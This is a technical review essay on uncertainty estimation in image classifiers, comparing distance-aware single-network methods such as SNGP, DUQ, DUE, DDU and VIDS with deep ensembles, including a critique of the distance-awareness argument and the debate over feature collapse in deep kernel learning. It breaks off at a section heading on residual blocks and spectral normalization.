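# Distance-aware uncertainty from a single neural network, compared with deep ensembles

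## Background: uncertainty from several networks and from one

A neural network that classifies images returns one probability per class, and its users tend to read the largest probability as the network's confidence. This often works tolerably well on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. A classifier with ten classes has to divide its probability among those ten even if the picture shows something else, and ordinary training does not make it spread the probability evenly in that case. Researchers in uncertainty quantification therefore want each prediction to come with a number that is high when the prediction deserves little trust.

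Distance-aware methods are usually compared with deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points and average their predicted probabilities. Distance-aware methods are designed to give comparable uncertainty from one pass through one network, by making its output less certain for inputs farther from the training data. Most of the founding papers on these single-pass methods appeared between 2020 and 2023.

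### The two parts of a classifier

It helps to cut a classifier in two. The feature extractor, meaning every layer before the last, turns an input $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$. The output layer turns that vector into one score per class, the logits:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the offsets $b_k$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 3 to every logit does not change them. With two classes and a gap of $g$, the larger probability is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

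Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, takes all of them into account. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can predict a flat distribution over classes for two reasons. A scrawled digit may sit halfway between a 1 and a 7, so two people would label it differently. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data would not reduce it. Alternatively, the training set may contain nothing like the input. This is epistemic uncertainty, and adding similar examples to the training set reduces it.

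In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a dataset to separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous images from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data. Their Dirty-MNIST mixes MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with extra digits that have several plausible labels. When they trained on increasing portions of it, the entropy of the network's softmax output stayed about the same, while their measure of epistemic uncertainty fell. The distinction helps in choosing which images to send to human labellers, because labelling inherently ambiguous images improves the network very little.

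Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the features. For example, a better camera may remove blur that no number of additional low-resolution images would resolve.

### Deep ensembles and their two scores

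Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training $M$ copies of the same network independently, with $M = 5$ as the default. Each copy trains on the whole training set, with its own random initial weights and its own shuffled order of the data. They also tried bagging, in which each copy trains on a random resample of the data, and found that it made performance worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks benefit from more data. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$.

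In regression, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part of the ensemble's uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

Gillis and Trappenberg, following Fort and colleagues, explain that copies of one network differ because training from different starting weights leads them to different low-loss regions of weight space, separated by high-loss barriers. The copies then agree closely on the training data but can disagree away from it, and an ensemble uses that disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

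Two scores come out of it. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H[\bar p]$. The mutual information is what remains of it after subtracting the members' own average entropy, so that

$$H[\bar p] = \mathrm{MI} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The left side is total uncertainty. Mean member entropy stands for the aleatoric part, because it is high when each network on its own finds the input ambiguous. Mutual information stands for the epistemic part, because it is high when the networks are individually sure of different answers. Four made-up cases with two classes and four members, with entropy in bits, show how the split behaves:

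| Probability of class A, by member | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same predictive entropy for different reasons, and their mutual information differs. Mukhoti and colleagues found this pattern in a one-dimensional toy problem with five networks. Where the training labels overlapped, all five networks had high entropy. In a gap with no training data, some had high entropy and others low. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in both places, but its mutual information was high only in the gap.

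The row with 0.6 and 0.4 illustrates an objection that Gillis and Trappenberg take from Wimmer and colleagues, that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty. The members favour different classes, yet the score is close to zero because each member is unsure. There is also a problem with applying the definition to an ensemble. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters, and as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) makes explicit, this only has a meaning if the parameters are random. An ensemble consists of a few trained weight settings, and the formula treats them as equally likely draws from a distribution that nobody has computed.

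Ensembles owe most of their reputation to benchmark results. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ten-member ensembles with several methods that need less computation on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, the ensembles were the most accurate under corruption, and their confidence matched their accuracy best at the stronger levels. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no gain at medium or high corruption, so size alone did not explain the result. Larger ensembles, up to 50 members, did somewhat better, but five members gave most of the benefit. On MNIST, however, an approximate Bayesian method held up better under heavy shift.

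Gillis and Trappenberg still described ensembles as the gold standard in July 2026, but added that their lead narrows once each member is properly calibrated.

### What the tests measure

Ovadia and colleagues distinguished two ways test inputs can differ from the training data. Under distribution shift, the inputs change but the same labels still apply, as when a photograph of a dog is out of focus. An ideal classifier's confidence then falls at the same rate as its accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training classes or domain, so no answer the classifier can give is right, and its uncertainty should be high whichever class it picks.

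Because shifted inputs still have correct labels, a tester can compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If predictions in a bin have 0.90 confidence and 75% are right, the bin's gap is 0.15. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to this average before dividing by the number of predictions, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

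ECE and NLL both have known defects. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies has perfect ECE but is useless. NLL avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

For OOD inputs, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) adopted AUROC because it does not require choosing a threshold. The paper also set the baseline that later methods have to beat, which is the largest softmax probability of an ordinary network.

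Papers in this field often use the same few datasets. Researchers train on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and then score OOD detection on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. SVHN is a far-OOD test because house numbers look little like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD test, which is harder. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, note that CIFAR-100's pickup trucks are semantically close to CIFAR-10's trucks. It is not obvious that a flat distribution over classes is the best prediction for such images. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, the softmax entropy of one ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.944 against SVHN and 0.894 against CIFAR-100.

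*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the standard test sets for distribution shift. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of corruption applied by algorithm, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of each image. The images are for testing only, because the corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for a network that has trained on them.

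### Why an ordinary network grows confident far from its data

Overconfidence on unusual inputs comes partly from the arithmetic of the output layer. With two classes and no offsets, the gap between the logits is linear in the features. An input with a gap of 2 gets a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$, which is reasonable for an input moderately clear of the boundary between the classes. If another input's features point in the same direction but lie five times further out, its gap is 10 and its confidence is above 0.9999. The entropy drops from about 0.53 bits to less than 0.001, even though there may be no training example anywhere near the second input.

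The output layer's confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, not distance from the training data. Moving away from the boundary raises confidence, and it usually also means eventually moving away from all the training data. Constant offsets have little effect, because a fixed amount soon becomes negligible as the gap between class scores grows. Moving exactly parallel to the boundary leaves that gap unchanged, so confidence does not fall in that direction either.

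This matters because the feature extractor does not always keep strange inputs from landing far out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large class of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The class includes ReLU networks, whose hidden units output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there on the logits grow linearly, one of them outpaces the rest, and the probability of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region.

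Temperature scaling, a common way of calibrating a trained network, divides all logits by a constant, but this does not prevent high confidence far from the data. With a constant of 2, the gap of 10 becomes 5 and the confidence falls to 0.993, but for an input twice as far out it is again above 0.9999. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem by adding an output class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the data.

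The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore shows a tendency of the architecture but leaves open how much that tendency contributes to overconfidence on real images. Overconfidence is easy to produce. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The confidence score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score even higher. A network's confidence can thus rank inputs fairly well even when its probabilities are far too high.

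Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do not behave like this. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from all the training points, every term approaches zero, so the logits do too, and the probabilities approach an even split. They called getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

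### From several networks to one

An ensemble offers some protection here because its members may extrapolate differently. But Liu and colleagues note that where every member is confident far from the data, the average is confident too, as in the last row of the table above.

The more immediate reason to look for an alternative was that an ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five computations for every prediction. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but takes proportionally more hardware. Liu and colleagues were concerned with predictions that a device must make on the spot, where repeated runs are not feasible. Letting the members share most of their weights reduces these demands, but it tends to remove the differences that made the ensemble useful. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that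 the members of BatchEnsemble, a popular design of this type, compute nearly the same function.

Single-pass methods give up on disagreement between members and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They therefore depend on a feature extractor that does not map unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features, a failure known as feature collapse. They fall into three families:

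- **Class centroids.** The network learns a central point in feature space for each class, and an input far from every centroid counts as uncertain. The best-known example is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from 2020.
- **Gaussian process output layers.** A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions whose variance grows away from the training points under common kernels, replaces the linear output layer. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) work this way.
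- **Feature density.** The softmax layer stays as it is. After training, a separate probability model fitted to the training features shows how densely they fill the neighbourhood of a new input, and low density counts as epistemic uncertainty. This is the approach of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose method goes by the initials DDU.

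## Why uncertainty should depend on distance from the training data

Centroid, Gaussian process and density methods all assume that a model should be less certain about inputs farther from its training data. The best-known argument for this is in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP. Liu and colleagues extended the argument in a longer version in 2022.

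### The worst-case argument

All possible inputs fall into either a known domain, which supplies the training data, or an unknown domain, which contains everything else. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the unknown domain includes every image without a digit. For a weather chatbot, it includes every message about another subject. Training shows the model how labels depend on inputs only in the known domain, but a deployed chatbot has to return probabilities for whatever its users type.

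Liu and colleagues score the model's predictions with a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. They rule out ECE because a useless classifier can score perfectly on it. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting the true class as 1 and the others as 0. Both scores are upper bounds on the calibration error, so a low score also keeps that error low.

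Ideally, the model would minimise its expected score over all inputs. It cannot, because no amount of data from the known domain reveals the labels in the unknown one. The argument therefore asks for the model with the best worst case:

$$\inf_{p}\ \sup_{p^*}\ S(p, p^*)$$

Here $p$ is the model's predictive distribution, $p^*$ is the true one and $S$ is the expected score. The true distribution has to agree with the training data inside the known domain, but it can be anything outside. The model's predictions are fixed first, then scored on the worst labels this allows.

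Since the two domains do not overlap, the expected score splits into two parts. In the known domain the model keeps what it has learned. In the unknown domain, nature can choose the worst label for each input separately, which is always the class that the model thought least likely. Under the Brier score, the loss at that input is then

$$\sum_k p_k^2 + 1 - 2\min_k p_k$$

Giving all $K$ classes probability $1/K$ minimizes the sum of squared probabilities and maximizes the smallest probability, so a uniform prediction has the lowest worst-case loss. With ten classes, its loss is 0.90 whatever the label is. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 0.009 if it is right and 1.81 if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the log score.

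Putting the two parts together gives their formula for the optimal prediction, in which $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the known domain:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\; p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) + \frac{1}{K}\; p^*(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$$

Suppose that the learned probability of the top class is 0.91, again with ten classes. The model's confidence should be 0.90 if the input belongs to the known domain with probability 0.99, but only 0.18 if that probability is 0.1.

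The proof treats the two domains separately, so it covers only inputs whose domain is known and whose weight is therefore 0 or 1. When the domain is in doubt, the mixture is no longer exactly the best worst-case prediction. Suppose there are two classes, the learned prediction is 0.9 and 0.1, and the input is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar. The mixture gives 0.7 and 0.3. An adversary who controls the unfamiliar cases would always pick the second class, raising its true probability to 0.55. The expected log loss is then 0.82, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Uncertainty should still depend on the domain, but doubt about the domain calls for more caution than the mixture provides.

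### From domain probability to distance

The theorem assumes that the probability of an input belonging to the known domain is given. Liu and colleagues use it to show that the optimal prediction depends on this probability, and do not intend it as a practical algorithm. They argue that estimating the probability requires a good notion of distance between the input and the training data, and conclude that distance awareness is necessary for high-quality uncertainty.

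The theorem does not include that last step. Distance is one way to tell whether an input is familiar, but a model could also learn this from examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier methods that use adversarial training or generative models to aim for the same optimal prediction.

Distance from the training data also doesn't always show whether an input belongs to a model's domain. A handwritten B may differ from an 8 by only a few pixels, but it is outside a digit classifier's domain. An 8 in very unusual handwriting may be farther from every training image and still be in the domain. One could choose a distance that puts every digit closer to the training data than every letter, but that requires already knowing which inputs belong to the domain. I think the argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that a model needs some estimate of whether an input is familiar.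 Distance is an attractive estimate because it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Regression allows a simpler argument without an adversary. If the true function and the network's approximation each change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and they agree at some training point, then at distance $d$ from that point they can differ by at most $2Ld$. The largest possible error therefore grows with distance. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) treats a bound based on this kind of smoothness as the trivial case of a distance-aware estimate. Its networks consist of piecewise polynomials that join at points called knots.

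### Average distance and nearest distance

Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its prediction, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}}\, d_X(x, x')$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $d_X$ is a distance that suits the data. The quantity $d$ is thus the average distance from the input to the training data. Their standard example of a model with this property is a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel.

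However, this Gaussian process does not satisfy the definition. Let the inputs be numbers, with half of the training data at $-10$ and half at $+10$. Every point between them has the same average distance to the data, because a step away from one group is an equal step towards the other. The average is $(10+10)/2 = 10$ at 0 and $(20+0)/2 = 10$ at 10. But a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 is almost certain at 10, where it has data, and about as uncertain as it can be at 0, so its uncertainty cannot be a function $v$ of the average distance. A model that did satisfy the definition would be as uncertain in the middle of the gap as at the training points.

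In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues used the average squared distance, which makes the problem worse. In the example it equals $x^2 + 100$, which is 100 at 0 and 200 at 10, so the middle of the gap counts as the point closest to the data. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the average squared distance to a dataset always equals the squared distance to the dataset's mean plus a constant, so the measure ignores the shape of the data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the squared definition and proves that its own method satisfies it under certain conditions. The proof therefore gives little information about how the method behaves in a gap between clusters.

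Later work mostly measures distance from the nearest training point. The 2025 spline paper uses the nearest knot, and *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) uses the closest training point or knot. In the example, this puts 0 at distance 10 and 10 at distance 0, as one would want. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) states that variance should be smallest closest to the training data and increase with distance. It found this behaviour in SNGP and in two Bayesian methods based on generalised linear models.

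Even the nearest-point version does not fit a Gaussian process exactly. With training points at 0 and 2 and a length scale of 1, the inputs 1 and $-1$ are equally far from their nearest training point, but the variance is 0.35 at 1 and 0.63 at $-1$. This difference seems reasonable, since 1 has data on both sides and $-1$ has data on only one, and it suggests treating distance awareness as a matter of degree. The two spline papers do so with a score that is higher the more reliably uncertainty increases with distance from the nearest knot.

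Liu and colleagues prove that if SNGP's feature extractor keeps distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs, the prediction approaches a uniform distribution as the input moves infinitely far from the training data. No image is infinitely far from the training data, so the result has the same limitation as Hein and colleagues' theorem.

### How much caution is right

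A uniform prediction is the best prediction against an adversary, but most test data are not adversarial. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% on clean images to 79.0% on corrupted ones, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. A model that returned uniform predictions for all the corrupted images would discard much useful information.

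They concede in a footnote that the uniform strategy is conservative. It assumes that the labels of unfamiliar inputs are as bad as possible for the model and that all the classes are clearly different. Their example is a cancer prognosis model, where the worst case is a different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. When a new class resembles a known one, as the pickup trucks do, they accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense but say that such cases fall outside their analysis. This limits the theorem's scope but does not explain how a model should tell the two situations apart.

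Distance to the decision boundary also carries information, since a classifier is most likely to get inputs near the boundary wrong. Liu and colleagues consider it as important as distance to the training data. They recommend distance to the boundary for finding ambiguous examples when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and distance to the data when a shift is likely and the worst case matters. SNGP uses both, because it divides each logit by a factor that grows with the variance.

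Two other papers also warn against using distance alone. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that combining softmax confidence with a simple distance to class centroids did not help detect a classifier's errors. The distance score overlapped only moderately with the softmax scores (rank correlation of about 0.39), and the paper suggests, without having tested it, that the rest of the distance signal may be mostly noise for this purpose. It also notes that its distance measure was crude and that better ones might behave differently. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments by other researchers in which feature density alone did not reliably indicate whether a prediction was correct, and gave poor calibration under distribution shift.

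### Surface distance and semantic distance

The definition of distance awareness requires a distance that suits the data. For sentences, this distance would compare meanings, not count changed words. SNGP, however, constrains the network using distances between raw inputs, such as pixel values. Liu and colleagues distinguish this surface distance from the semantic distance that people care about. Either distance can be large when the other is small. Noise changes many pixels of a photograph but leaves its content alone, and adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

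Liu and colleagues reply that a network which preserves surface distance also preserves semantic distance, though more loosely. Suppose the distance between two inputs' features always lies between $L_1$ and $L_2$ times their surface distance. If the semantic distance for some pair is $\rho$ times the surface distance, the feature distance lies between $L_1/\rho$ and $L_2/\rho$ times the semantic distance. This is true, but the guarantee can be very weak. If adding "not" to a sentence makes $\rho$ equal to 50, the lower bound is only $L_1/50$. The network may then give a sentence and its negation almost the same features, which the lower bound is meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues claim only a basic guarantee, and describe the improvements they measured on images and text as perhaps surprising.

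Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, is a more direct way to teach it which differences matter. When models trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its images from those of CIFAR-100, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.893 and SNGP 0.902. Training with AugMix, an augmentation method for images, raised these scores to 0.923 and 0.925. Part of the gain may come from a better classifier, because AugMix also raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images from 79.0% to 87.5%. The gain did not carry over to the reverse test, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, where all four models scored between 0.795 and 0.798.

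### Learning which shifts matter

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, criticise fixed distances for a different reason: some shifts do no harm. They consider a logistic regression with one input variable. In one case the training data lie close to the decision boundary, and in the other they lie only at the extreme values. The test inputs cover the whole range in both cases, so many are far from the training data. In the first case, predictions stay accurate because the model has seen where one class gives way to the other. In the second, the model has to guess where the boundary falls, and its performance deteriorates. A fixed distance would raise the uncertainty in both cases.

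A defender of the worst-case argument could answer that the data near the boundary do not rule out another change of class farther out. The model extrapolates correctly because the relationship is logistic, which one cannot assume in the worst-case analysis. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one may assume that a learned relationship continues beyond the data.

Slavutsky and Blei propose VIDS (variational inference under distribution shifts), a Bayesian method that keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the output layer. In the usual Bayesian treatment, this distribution depends only on the training data, so a new input cannot change it. In VIDS, the prior (the distribution before any labels are observed) also depends on the new input.

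Their example has two input variables, the second of which has the same value in every training input. Its weight therefore has the same effect as the intercept, and the training data determine only a combination of the two. For a test input with a different value, the weight and the intercept affect the prediction differently, so the input shows, even without a label, that this weight is uncertain. In practice, a small network takes the average training features and the new input's features, and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight. The final prediction averages over several draws of the weights. VIDS learns how much a given displacement from the training data should affect its uncertainty.

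Learning this requires shifted data, which are usually unavailable during training. VIDS imitates them with small random subsamples of the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough subsamples, at least one will probably resemble the true test distribution. The proof divides the input space into regions and assumes that nearly all test inputs fall in regions containing training data, so it does not cover inputs well outside the training data, which are the ones the worst-case argument is about. The number of subsamples proven to be enough grows exponentially with the number of regions, and the experiments used 10 or 30.

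They compared VIDS with SNGP, DUE and Park and Blei's earlier method, DUL, on two synthetic problems. In the regression problem, the outcome equals the input plus noise. The training inputs run from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. In the classification problem, the training data leave out the inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, where the class changes.

| Method | RMSE, regression | Accuracy, classification | Calibration error, classification |
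|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 0.880 | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 0.844 | 0.099 |

SNGP's regression error is very large. For comparison, predicting 0.25, the middle of the training range, for every test input would give an RMSE of about 0.39. Slavutsky and Blei attribute the result to overfitting. It may also arise because a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, usually zero, away from the data. A model that was exactly right up to 0.5 and predicted zero beyond it would have an RMSE of about 0.54. If so, SNGP did poorly because its predictions moved back toward the prior mean while the true pattern continued beyond the training data.

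On real data, VIDS was the most accurate of the four in all six classification tests, which used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of faces. It also had the lowest or a comparable error on three small regression datasets. These tests measured accuracy and prediction error, so the evidence that VIDS gives better uncertainty comes from the synthetic problems. Slavutsky and Blei did not compare it with a deep ensemble.

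## Feature collapse and the constraints meant to prevent it

Feature collapse undermines all three families of single-pass methods. When an unfamiliar input has the same features as a training example, no output layer can distinguish them.

### How a classifier loses the difference

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the standard illustration of feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a classifier on points in a plane drawn from two Gaussian blobs, one for each class, then passed a grid of unrelated points through the trained feature extractor. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a grid point marked with a star, which had started away from both blobs, landed on top of one class's training data. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization, both explained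 below, kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

Feature collapse does not hurt the unconstrained network's performance on its training task. Suppose the two classes are round, equally large blobs centred at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the feature extractor keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The network can still separate the classes as well as any other network. But the point $(3, 50)$ has the feature 3, the same as the centre of the right-hand blob, although it lies 50 units away.

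Ordinary training encourages feature collapse. Liu and colleagues describe how driving the training loss towards zero forces the logits of the training examples to become very large, which a network often achieves by stretching its features along the directions that separate the classes. The network can drop differences that don't help separate the classes, because they do nothing to reduce the loss. Dropping some detail is necessary, since a network that kept all of it would generalize poorly from limited data. But the dropped details may be the ones that mark an input as unfamiliar. For example, training a classifier on cats and dogs does not reward features that record whether a picture contains an animal at all.

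Mukhoti and colleagues found signs of the same problem in images. They trained several networks on Dirty-MNIST and measured the feature density of its digits and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The densities of the two datasets overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Because the architecture and the normalization both differed, the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

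### Does the deep-kernel objective reward collapse?

Putting a Gaussian process on top of the network may add a further pressure. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly its outputs at two inputs are correlated. In deep kernel learning, the kernel compares the features of the inputs, and training adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's settings together. For regression, the usual objective is the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability that the model gives to all $N$ training labels $\mathbf{y}$ jointly:

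$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K + \sigma_n^2 I\rvert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \text{const}$$

$K$ contains the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The term containing the labels measures how well the model fits the data. The log-determinant term penalizes flexible models, and many users expected it to prevent overfitting.

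Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argued that maximizing the marginal likelihood can encourage feature collapse when the kernel contains a whole network. Nearly every kernel has a learnable overall scale $\sigma_f^2$. They proved that once training has found the best scale, the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood equals $-N/2$ for $N$ training points, whatever the rest of the kernel. Trained models can therefore differ only in the log-determinant term. The determinant is small when the training points are highly correlated, and a network can increase their correlation by giving them similar features. For two training points with a kernel scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 reduces the determinant from 1.02 to 0.04. The penalty, which is half the log of the determinant, falls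 by 1.6.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues argued that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can move training points arbitrarily close together and the noise variance can shrink to zero. They noted that the network's limited capacity prevents this in practice.

The originators of deep kernel learning replied four years later. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best scale is not a fixed number, because it depends on the features and the labels. Substituting it into the objective gives, up to a constant,

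$$-\frac{N}{2}\log\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{y}^\top(\hat K + \hat\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert \hat K + \hat\sigma_n^2 I\rvert$$

where the hats mean that the overall scale has been divided out. The labels still appear, so fit still matters. They add that if the determinant really dominated, an ordinary Gaussian process would learn an enormous length scale and its fits would look almost like straight lines, which does not happen.

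The two training points show that each position is partly right. Raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 raises this objective by 2.3 if both have the label 1, but lowers it by 2.3 if their labels are 1 and $-1$. The objective therefore strongly rewards merging points with the same label, but it does not reward correlating everything, and it can grow without limit only where the labels are compatible. A flexible network can go further by arranging the training points in order of their labels, so that neighbours are highly correlated and the fit stays good. The objective does not include unfamiliar inputs, so their collapse is a side effect, which is likely when a network maps varied training inputs to almost the same place.

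Ober and colleagues also tested deep kernel learning on a one-dimensional regression problem with 200 points. The fit was jagged, and the model's outputs were almost perfectly correlated across all inputs. The model overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error. Runs that ended with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood, which supports their account of the mechanism. Training on small random batches reduced the overfitting. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 200 for a pretrained network predicting age from photographs of faces, the training objective improved, but the test log-likelihood fell from $-4.7$ to $-10.4$.

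The theory directly covers only regression, but a classifier trained on 5,000 MNIST digits without small batches overfit in a similar way. Sampling many settings of the network's weights instead of optimizing one removed the problem on the one-dimensional data, but took much more computation. Wilson and colleagues accept that deep kernels need careful training. They suggest pretraining the network and freezing it, or using a conditional version of the marginal likelihood, which did better on small datasets in their earlier work.

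### Keeping distances within bounds

Most single-pass methods instead restrict the feature extractor itself. They aim for a mapping that is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for every pair of inputs

$$L_1\, d_X(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d_X(x_1, x_2)$$

with constants $0 < L_1 < L_2$. The lower bound rules out collapse, since inputs that are far apart must have features some distance apart. The upper bound keeps the features from jumping when the input barely changes, as when someone adds faint noise to a photograph. Neither is enough alone. A network that gives every input the same features satisfies the upper bound perfectly, and one that multiplies all distances by a million satisfies the lower.

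Researchers have sought this property in three main ways. DUQ, the centroid method, uses a two-sided gradient penalty, which an earlier paper introduced for training image generators. This term in the training loss grows as the size of the gradient with respect to the input moves above or below a fixed target. The penalty is easy to implement but is only a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that its effect depends heavily on its weight in the loss. Liu and colleagues found that it could make the training of deep residual networks unstable and restrict them too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. Even when the gradient is the right size, the output is only sure to change in some direction, and the features may still ignore all the others.

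Invertible networks give the strongest guarantee. Their layers are all reversible and never reduce the number of values that represent the input, so two different inputs cannot end up with identical features. But these networks need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, judged them impractical beyond low-resolution images such as those of CIFAR-10.

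SNGP, DUE and DDU all use the third approach, which combines residual connections with spectral normalization. It requires much less computation than an invertible network, and training is more stable than with a gradient penalty.

### Residual blocks and spectral normalization

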